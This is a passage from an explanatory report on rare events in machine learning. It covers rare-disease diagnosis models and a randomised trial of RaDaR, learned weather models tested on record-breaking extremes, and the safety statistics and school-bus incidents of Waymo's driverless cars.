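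To create a synthetic case, Chen and colleagues drew symptoms from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, according to how often patients with the disease have them. They made some symptoms vaguer, replaced a few with symptoms of similar diseases, and often left some out when the list was long. They then had GPT-4o write up the case without giving it the name of the disease, which kept it from reproducing the textbook description. Afterwards, they gave it the name and had it correct any mistakes.

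In experiments with a smaller model, adding synthetic cases helped most with diseases that had no real cases in the training data, raising accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. The gains diminished as more synthetic cases were added. Accuracy grew roughly as the number of synthetic cases per disease raised to the power 0.082, so going from one case to 30 multiplied accuracy by only about 1.3. Synthetic cases also require a description of the disease. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases lacked a usable one and do not appear in RaDaR's training data.

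Further training can also make a model worse on unfamiliar patients. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that training on example cases often lowered accuracy on a group of rare-disease patients from a different source, perhaps because the model had memorised particular pairings of symptoms and diseases. RaDaR, however, did well at four hospitals whose records it had not trained on, so training evidently does not always have this effect.

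### Accuracy and cost

Chen and colleagues ran both systems on records from three of these hospitals, all in China. The table gives the share of cases in which each system ranked the right disease among its top five. DeepRare's figures come from subtracting the published differences.

| Hospital | Cases | DeepRare | RaDaR, coded symptoms only | RaDaR, full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 32% | 35% | 67% |
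| Xuanwu | 35 | 37% | 29% | 73% |
| Xijing | 27 | 63% | 56% | 84% |

RaDaR loses all or nearly all of its advantage when it is given coded symptoms instead of full notes, so the notes explain most of its lead over DeepRare, which relies heavily on coding. Chen and colleagues also could not fully reproduce DeepRare, because one of its matching programs was unavailable and they had only part of its case bank.

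No approach is best for every kind of record, and the order reverses on RareBench, a collection of coded cases. RaDaR had the right disease in its top five for 54% of them, while Zhao and colleagues report between 68% and 90% for DeepRare on the four parts they used. The exact gap means little because the two teams did not use identical cases or grading. In Chen and colleagues' own test on RareBench, a matching program called LIRICAL ranked the right disease first more often than any language model did.

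Chen and colleagues report that DeepRare takes roughly 5–10 minutes per case. They did not try it on their largest test, whose 12,938 cases would have taken 45 to 90 days to run one at a time. Ten minutes hardly matters to a patient who has waited for years, but it would matter to a hospital that wanted to check all its records. RaDaR does not wait for searches, but it needs further training to add new knowledge. DeepRare can use a new report as soon as a search finds it, which is an advantage when researchers describe 260–280 new rare genetic diseases a year. Matching programs mainly take up the time of experts, who have to code symptoms properly.

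### Would doctors reach the diagnosis sooner?

Chen and colleagues reviewed the records of 113 patients who were eventually diagnosed with a rare disease. For each visit, they gave RaDaR only the information available by then, and it listed up to ten diseases. In 61% of patients, the list included the correct disease at least one visit before doctors first suspected it. One patient had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and blood tests had found no genetic cause. RaDaR listed PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit, and the doctors considered it at the fourth. The mutation in such patients exists only in some tissues, so blood tests often miss it.

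RaDaR's average lead over doctors was 1.9 months. These patients had waited an average of 46 months from their first symptoms until a doctor suspected their disease, but 40 of those months had passed before they reached the two specialist hospitals in the study. RaDaR might save more time if doctors used it before patients reached such hospitals, though those doctors would also see far more patients without a rare disease.

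### The randomised trial

In June 2026 Chen and colleagues reported a randomised trial testing whether RaDaR improves doctors' diagnoses. They recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals through social media, and 76 completed the trial. The physicians worked in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology and had a median of four years' experience.

The 50 cases came from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and all were confirmed rare diseases. Each case description ended before the diagnosis or any test that would settle it. Chen and colleagues paired physicians by specialty and experience, assigned one of each pair to a control group and the other to a RaDaR group, and gave both the same five cases from their specialty. Physicians first diagnosed the cases unaided and then tried again with help. The control group could search the internet but could not use language models, while the RaDaR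 group had both the internet and RaDaR.

| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

Physicians who had help diagnosed correctly 21.4 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one more correct diagnosis in every five cases, without taking longer. Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group a physician belonged to, and they counted closely related diagnoses as correct. The benefit did not differ significantly by experience or specialty, but the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

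Physicians with RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong. Out of every 100 cases, the control group gave 72 wrong answers, about 20 of them with high confidence. The RaDaR group gave 51 wrong answers, about 33 of them with high confidence. RaDaR therefore reduced mistakes overall but increased high-confidence mistakes, which doctors are least likely to recheck. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and ask for safeguards before hospitals use the model.

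Eight physicians dropped out, but this probably doesn't explain the result. If the groups began with 42 each, as planned, two left the control group and six left the RaDaR group. Even if those six had got every case wrong and the two who left the control group had got every case right, the RaDaR group would still have led by 42% to 31%.

A more serious limit is that the control group could not use language models, so the trial doesn't show that RaDaR helps more than an ordinary chatbot would. The trial also used written cases, so it can't show whether patients would get better tests or treatment. There is even less evidence from doctors using DeepRare. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes DeepRare's clinical impact as still to be proven.

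### Rare diseases with good records

Most benchmark cases come from published reports, so they are well documented even though the diseases are rare. Doctors who write up a patient for a journal tend to choose clear examples and examine them thoroughly. The cases Reese and colleagues used average 16 coded terms each, whereas the Xinhua Hospital patients in DeepRare's tests average four.

A language model may also have been trained on the published report, including the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues reworded such cases and added unpublished hospital records, but accept that they cannot rule this out. DeepRare also searches the web as it works, so it could still find the original article even though Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies of the test cases from its case bank. The Xinhua Hospital cases are better evidence because they were never published. DeepRare ranked the right disease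 first in 58% of them.

It is also hard to say how well these systems do on the rarest diseases. Zhao and colleagues looked separately at diseases with ten or fewer test cases. DeepRare got more than 80% of the cases right for 31.8% of these diseases, while DeepSeek-V3 alone did so for 23.5%. But their largest collection has 2,283 cases of 2,150 diseases, or about one each, and a disease with a single test case can score only 0% or 100%. Diseases with few test cases are also not necessarily the rarest in the population.

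### Patients with common diseases

A system that looks for rare diseases can suggest one for a patient who has an ordinary illness. Researchers have to test the system on such patients to measure how often this happens, but the main tests of Exomiser, DeepRare and RaDaR described above left them out. Even the benchmark task that Chen and colleagues call "rare disease screening" includes only patients with rare diseases.

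DeepRare's Boston test set shows how many patients this leaves out. Zhao and colleagues began with 331,794 hospital discharge summaries and removed 318,976 of them, or 96%, because a language model found no rare disease among the diagnosis codes. DeepRare's main procedure repeats until it has at least one rare disease to name. If a hospital had run it on every summary, about 96% of the resulting lists would have contained only wrong diagnoses, even with perfect performance on the rest. (A few of the excluded patients may have had a rare disease that nobody had recognised.)

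Zhao and colleagues built DeepRare for people who already have reason to suspect a rare disease, and they list screening as a limitation they have only begun to address. Suggesting too many rare diseases may do little harm in a specialist clinic, where such diseases are common and an expert reviews the list. In general practice, most suggestions would be false alarms because so few patients have a rare disease, just as most alarms for a rare X-ray finding are false. Each one could lead to genetic tests, specialist visits and months of worry. The extra confidence in the RaDaR trial is a particular concern here, since a doctor who trusts a wrong suggestion may stop looking for the ordinary explanation.

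A trial could give doctors a realistic mix of patients and count how often a diagnostic system leads them to abandon a correct diagnosis of a common disease. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a hospital's entire records for possible rare diseases. Its usefulness will depend largely on how often it wrongly flags patients with common diseases.

### When no record exists

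Retrieval can supply only what someone has written down and made searchable. It can supply a lot about a disease with 300 published cases, and what it finds may be enough even for one with three. But some patients have a disease that nobody has described yet. Until recently, this was true of everyone with one of the 260–280 genetic diseases first described this year.

DeepRare would give the wrong answer to a patient whose disease is not yet known. It discards any symptom without a close match in the standard vocabulary and any proposed disease without a close match in Orphanet or OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. It then keeps searching until some known disease remains. It cannot give the more accurate answer that no known disease fits. Benchmarks don't penalise this, because answers can be graded only for cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

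Exomiser draws on the effects of genes in animals as well as on human cases, so it may identify a gene as a possible cause before anyone has linked that gene to a human disease. Confirming the link usually requires finding other people with the same mutation and similar symptoms. MyGene2, a website where families, clinicians and researchers share cases, exists partly for this purpose. The record of a patient whom no system can yet diagnose may therefore help to diagnose a later patient.

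## Forecasting record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather has no precedent in the local archive. Researchers can test how this gap affects a forecasting model by deleting known extremes from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it still forecasts them.

### Two ways to make a forecast

Conventional forecasting programs solve physical equations. They divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, start from an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell, and calculate step by step how these will change. The same equations apply on an ordinary day and in a hurricane. The programs approximate processes that are too small for the grid, and an approximation that works on most days may fail in extreme conditions.

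Engineers train a learned weather model on snapshots of the global atmosphere, typically six hours apart, until it can predict each snapshot from the one before without solving these equations. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, with each prediction used as the input for the next. The snapshots usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre ECMWF made by combining observations with a physical model.

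Learned weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones and are often more accurate. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned model GraphCast did better than HRES, ECMWF's main physical forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. But such scores average over the whole globe and every day in the test period, so a rare disaster barely affects them.

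Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of extreme weather. Learned models were mostly better than physical models at forecasting the paths of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) and extreme temperatures of a kind found in their training data. Physical models tended to be better at forecasting how intense an event would become.

A violent cyclone can follow an ordinary path because the large-scale winds that steer it are not rare. When the path is unusual, learned models can lose their advantage. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, forecast cyclone paths better than physical models overall, but worse for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

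### Deleting the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model could forecast the strongest cyclones after training only on weaker ones. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little computing power to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. To remove the strongest cyclones, which have the lowest air pressure at their centres, they deleted every snapshot in which pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three classes of strength. They also prepared three other reduced datasets and trained five copies of the model on each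 dataset. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Snapshots left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but none with strong cyclones | About the same |
| All with strong cyclones anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak, barely below 980 hPa |
| Those with strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | In that ocean, many storms well below 970 hPa |
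| Those with strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, many storms well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how the third model failed. Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts with each type of model by varying the starting conditions slightly. In nearly all the full model's forecasts, Lee reached Category 5, but about a day late. In every forecast from the model trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered to no more than a moderate Category 3, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

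When a forecast began with a storm already past the 988 hPa threshold, this model weakened the storm towards the range of its training data. A few of its forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The random deletions rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the failure. A breakdown in the physics doesn't explain it either, because the full model and the one trained without strong cyclones both violated the known balance between wind and pressure in real cyclones to about the same extent near the storm's centre.

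The reduced data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing moisture, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air, so pressure and wind are related differently. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, because they work the same way. The model trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full model on three of 13 storms there.

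Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the failure, because the model trained without strong cyclones matched the model trained on the full data on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

The experiment tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather. It also required the model to extrapolate a long way, from Category 2 to Category 5 storms, so it doesn't rule out success at smaller extrapolations. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but training 25 copies of even this model took a lot of computation, and they did not repeat the experiment on others.

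### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

On 16 April 2024, a 100 by 100 km area around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. Two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm.

This looks like the ability that FourCastNet lacked, but Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways in which a model could make such a forecast:

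- Extrapolation means learning from weaker events in the same place and going beyond them.
- Translocation means learning from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way.

The Dubai storm was unprecedented only locally. It was an extratropical cyclone, the ordinary kind of storm outside the tropics, and the training data contained many such storms that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues call such an event a regional gray swan. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data.

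To find out which ability GraphCast had used, researchers altered ten years of its training data, capping rainfall in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and leaving the Dubai records unchanged. After GraphCast was trained further on the altered data, its rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. Its global accuracy hardly changed.

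This is strong evidence that GraphCast transfers what it learns from other regions to Dubai, but weaker evidence against its ability to extrapolate. The cyclone experiment deleted strong storms, whereas this one lowered the recorded rainfall, so that air wet enough to produce 60 mm of rain appeared to produce only 30 mm. Training on these altered records could have caused GraphCast to cap its rainfall forecasts when it otherwise would not have.

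Sun and colleagues also looked at five of the heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020–2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. A model that underestimates events within the range of its training data is unlikely to forecast events beyond that range.

Smoothing is part of the reason. If a model forecasts a sharp burst of rain 100 kilometres from where it falls, the usual error measure counts two mistakes, one where the rain was forecast and one where it fell. Forecasting lighter rain over the whole area scores better. Small features are also harder for networks to learn and harder to predict many days ahead. A third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally rare at both lead times, so smoothing probably explains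 most of the difference.

Translocation is useful, particularly for places with few weather records, but it can't help forecast an event that has no precedent anywhere.

### Record heat, cold and wind

The cyclone and Dubai studies cover particular events, while *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every local heat, cold and wind record set over land in 2020, excluding Antarctica. A heat record was a temperature higher than any in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

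Across all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all the learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. They forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft limit near its previous extreme. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. The learned models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number.

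Choosing test cases by what happened can be misleading. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would be right in every case chosen this way. Even a sensible forecast will tend to fall short on record-breaking days, because the weather is often more extreme than anyone could have expected from the conditions beforehand. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. They also checked cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and the result was similar. Selection can't explain the whole gap, since HRES was tested on the same record-breaking days and fell short by much less.

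The main comparison followed the field's usual practice of judging learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of current conditions. HRES also beat operational versions of two learned models when all three were judged against the same data.

The count of records overstates the variety of events, because one heat wave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. Many of the records also did not involve disasters, since a mild January night can set a local heat record for the month.

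Messori and colleagues describe a study of heat and wind warnings in which HRES caught more of the extremes, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was more useful where precautions were cheap compared with the damage, and AIFS was more useful where they were expensive.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Zhang and colleagues tested only models that give a single forecast. Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts of what might happen. Such a model should be less likely to blur a storm, because it can put a strong storm in different places in different forecasts.

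In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it assigned to the storm's actual position. They excluded storms if their software could track a cyclone in too few of the forecasts.

| Learned model | Years | Storms scored | Share on which it located the storm better than the physical ensemble |
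|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

In the 2025 tests, FGN and GenCast improved on the physical ensemble more near cyclones than across the globe, so their good average scores did not conceal a general failure around storms. But both underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast period, while the physical ensemble's bias stayed below 10%. Both models preserved the relationship between wind and pressure. On a scale where −1 means the strongest winds always accompany the lowest pressures, FGN scored −0.83 and GenCast −0.84, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's data.

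The models may forecast peak winds that are too weak partly because their training data, ERA5, underestimates the winds in cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast still produced storms resembling ERA5's after further training on ECMWF's more accurate data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Poor documentation of cyclones may therefore explain much of what earlier studies attributed to their rarity.

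Neither study tests what happens when strong storms are absent from the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues included any cyclone that reached hurricane strength, and their models had trained on decades of such storms. Their study also covered only storms that occurred, so it did not measure false alarms about storms that never formed.

### Generating a storm that never happened

Record-breaking weather, like X-ray findings with no labelled examples, leaves researchers with no examples to reweight, so they have looked for ways to create some. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) turned an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one by making small changes to the simulated weather two days earlier.

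They used NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional physical solver with corrections learned from ERA5. The program is differentiable, meaning that a computer can work out how a small change anywhere in the starting weather would alter the forecast. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters. Hakim and Agrawal left the parameters alone and adjusted the starting weather, in 1,000 small steps, to reduce

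$$J = (h - g)^2 + \alpha_i \times (\text{size of the changes to the starting weather}) + \alpha_t \times (\text{size of the jump in the first hour})$$

Here *h* measures the forecast air pressure at a chosen place and time, and *g* is a target corresponding to an extremely deep storm. The second term keeps the starting weather close to what occurred, and the third prevents the search from adding unrealistic noise to it.

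Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. The place chosen for the simulation was near where Hurricane Sandy hit the east coast of the United States in 2012, after an unusual turn to the west. With the altered starting weather, the simulated Fiona also turned west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather outside the hurricane, which allowed it to merge with a disturbance in the upper atmosphere. The method produced similar storms from four other hurricanes.

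The result doesn't show how likely such a storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of about the same size to the starting temperatures, none produced a storm close to this one. The storm's strength also depends on α_i, which the user chooses. Multiplying α_i by ten weakened the storm to 950 hPa, and setting it to zero strengthened the storm to 896 hPa.

The method also depends on NeuralGCM simulating extreme storms accurately. The version used for the search has grid points 2.8 degrees (about 300 kilometres) apart, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. It gave the real Fiona a pressure of 985–990 hPa for most of the two days, when the true figure was 930–935. The search selects the starting weather that gives the lowest pressure, so it will exploit any error in the model that makes storms too deep. Running the altered weather through a finer version of NeuralGCM still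 gave a storm of 929 hPa, which is reassuring, but that version also uses learned corrections, which could also be wrong.

### Steering a simulation towards rare heat waves

Planners usually need to know how often an extreme will happen as well as what it might look like. The direct method is to run a physical model for thousands of simulated years and count the extremes, but this takes too much computing time with the most detailed models. Rare-event sampling reduces that time by concentrating on the simulations that are heading towards an extreme.

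Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, combined this method with a learned model. They studied week-long heat waves in France and the American Midwest using PlaSim, a fairly simple physical climate model, and trained a learned model on 100 years of PlaSim's output. Their procedure works like this:

1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July, with a target date of 1 August.
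2. At set times, use the learned model to forecast quickly how hot each simulation will be on the target date.
3. Copy the promising simulations, stop some of the others, and continue with PlaSim.
4. At the end, count the heat waves, correcting for the copying.

The correction uses weights. Suppose each simulation begins with a weight of 1/400, and the algorithm replaces one simulation with ten slightly different copies. Each copy then has a weight of 1/4,000. If six of the copies end in a heat wave, they add 6/4,000, or 0.15 percentage points, to the estimated probability of a heat wave. Without the weights, the copying would make heat waves seem far too common.

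Lancelin and colleagues checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. Their 400 steered simulations gave accurate frequencies for heat waves expected once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary ones were accurate only for heat waves expected about once in 50 years or more often. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method was more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation by most measures, but by one measure for France the gain was only 10 to 25 times for the rarest events.

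The learned model could not have done this alone. In 50,000 runs without PlaSim, it got the frequencies wrong even for heat waves expected once a decade. It was still useful for steering because it only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim produced the heat waves. The ranking still matters. An older method that copied whichever simulations were hottest at the time found no events rarer than about once a century, which falsely suggested that heat waves could get no worse.

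The frequencies are correct for PlaSim's climate, but Lancelin and colleagues state that they did not examine how well its rare events match real ones. If PlaSim makes the worst heat waves too mild, steering will produce precise but inaccurate estimates. Other physical models could replace PlaSim, but each has approximations that may fail in extreme conditions.

Lancelin's and Sun's teams both suggest adding the extremes from steered simulations to the training data of learned weather models. This would give a model examples that its existing training data lacks, whereas repeatedly training it on its own output tends to make extremes disappear. But the model would also learn the physical simulator's errors about those extremes, a risk that developers of driverless cars face when they train on simulated road scenarios.

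## Driverless cars and unusual road events

Driverless cars rarely meet strange events, such as a ladder sliding off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic down the wrong side of the street. Any one kind of event may come up once in millions of miles, but a fleet of taxis drives enough to meet many kinds. Most of the public evidence on how driverless cars cope with such events concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

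### Fixing failures one at a time

Fixing the cause of each failure as it occurs on the road barely improves a driverless car if the possible failures are numerous, individually rare and unlike one another. Suppose a car can fail in a million ways, each of which comes up once in 10 billion miles. Together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. Engineers would have to drive about 10 million miles to find the first 1,000 failures, and fixing all of those would lower the failure rate by only 0.1%.

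A driverless car could plausibly have a million ways to fail, because parts that work well separately can work badly together. A car with 100 subsystems has about 1.2 billion different groups of six, and fixing a fault in one group may not fix faults in the others.

The size of failures can cause the same trouble as their number. Imagine an insurance company that finds a way to prevent every kind of fire it has already paid for. After some decades it has got rid of the fires that used to happen every year or every ten years. If most of its expected losses come from fires that happen once in a thousand years, it has hardly reduced them, and it no longer gets the smaller fires that might have served as a warning. (Real losses have a ceiling, since an insurer can't owe more than the total of its policies. For cars, the number of different failures is usually the bigger problem.)

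However, a possible failure may be too unlikely to matter. The benefit of fixing failures depends on how quickly their frequency falls from the most common kind to the rarest. The table shows what share of all failures engineers would remove by fixing the most common kinds, assuming there are a million kinds in total.

| Frequency of the *k*-th most common failure | After 10 fixes | After 1,000 fixes |
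|---|---|---|
| The same for every *k* | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Proportional to 1/*k* (Zipf) | 20% | 52% |
| Proportional to 1/*k*² | 94% | 99.9% |

Removing 90% of failures would take about 237,000 fixes under the Zipf distribution, but ten would be enough if frequencies were proportional to 1/*k*².

A product also doesn't have to be free of failures to be useful. Large software companies sell programs with many bugs and fix them as customers complain. Failures in a car are more likely to kill someone, so the acceptable failure rate is far lower, but it is above zero because human drivers crash too. Testing and fixing may achieve an acceptable rate in one field and not in another. Some fixes cover many cases at once. For example, a car that avoids every solid object can avoid a ladder on the road without having seen one there before.

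Only measurement can settle which row of the table describes driving, and measuring rare failures takes a great deal of driving.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Suppose a car drives *n* miles without a failure, and let *p* be its chance of failing in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

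$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a car drives 3,000 miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 1,000 miles on average.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

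By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail the original test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

Estimating the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper limit on it. An estimate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. If the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many deaths, which would take the hundred cars 400 years.

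These calculations use only a car's driving record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose a car is either ten times as safe as a human driver or twice as dangerous. If an engineer thinks the two are equally likely, 100 million miles without a death raise her confidence that the car is the safer kind from 50% to 89%. The same miles would raise it from 90% to 99%, or from 10% to only 47%. Strong claims of safety are still hard to prove because the result depends so much on the evidence from before the driving.

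The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the car stays the same. Driverless cars often get new software, and a new release can introduce a failure that could not have occurred during the earlier miles.

### Waymo's record so far

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page. At about four million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million in July.

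Driverless cars have been involved in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Reyes Law, a law firm that reviewed the federal crash files, lists another in Tempe, Arizona, and one in Dallas in August 2026. Being involved in a fatal crash does not imply fault, and Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo car did not cause the Dallas crash. But the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes involving drivers who were not at fault.

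If the 271.3 million miles include one death in San Francisco and one in Tempe, the rate is about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, with an upper bound of about 2.3. Waymo's cars could therefore be anywhere from somewhat safer than the average American driver to twice as deadly. The comparison is also uneven, because the national figure includes motorways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

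Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, and the counts here come from the crash reductions it has published.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

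The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar result in an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 81% below. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other operators because they have to report crashes but not mileage.

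Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and its cities get little snow. Within those limits, the company seems to have matched or beaten human drivers on injury crashes, partly by testing its cars and fixing problems. The argument that failures are endless and unlike one another was too pessimistic about injury crashes, but it may still hold for deaths and for particular situations that barely affect the total. A good average can hide a serious failure, as it did with the pneumothorax patients who had no chest drain. The next failure caused no collisions, so it does not appear in the table.

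### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, its chief safety officer said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The unusual element was how two parts of the software interacted. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal regulator, describes features meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove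 on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The older features had not caused this before the release.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated the rising number of cases, and between 5 and 17 November the company sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected vehicles. By then the cars had received 12 citations for the fault. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over making way for another vehicle.

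The correction dealt with that conflict, but cars can pass a school bus for other reasons. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. Changing the priority between two rules could not have prevented this, because the software was uncertain about the signals and the worker's answer was wrong.

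Audacy, a radio company, reports that another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March. The safety board is also looking at cars that drove past lowered railway-crossing arms and one that drove the wrong way on a university campus. Neither kind of incident is obviously connected to the feature that Waymo changed.

On 6 November 2026 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The number of incidents per month may still have fallen a lot, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, and the period since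 then is several times longer. Outsiders cannot check this because NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, although schools were closed for part of that time.

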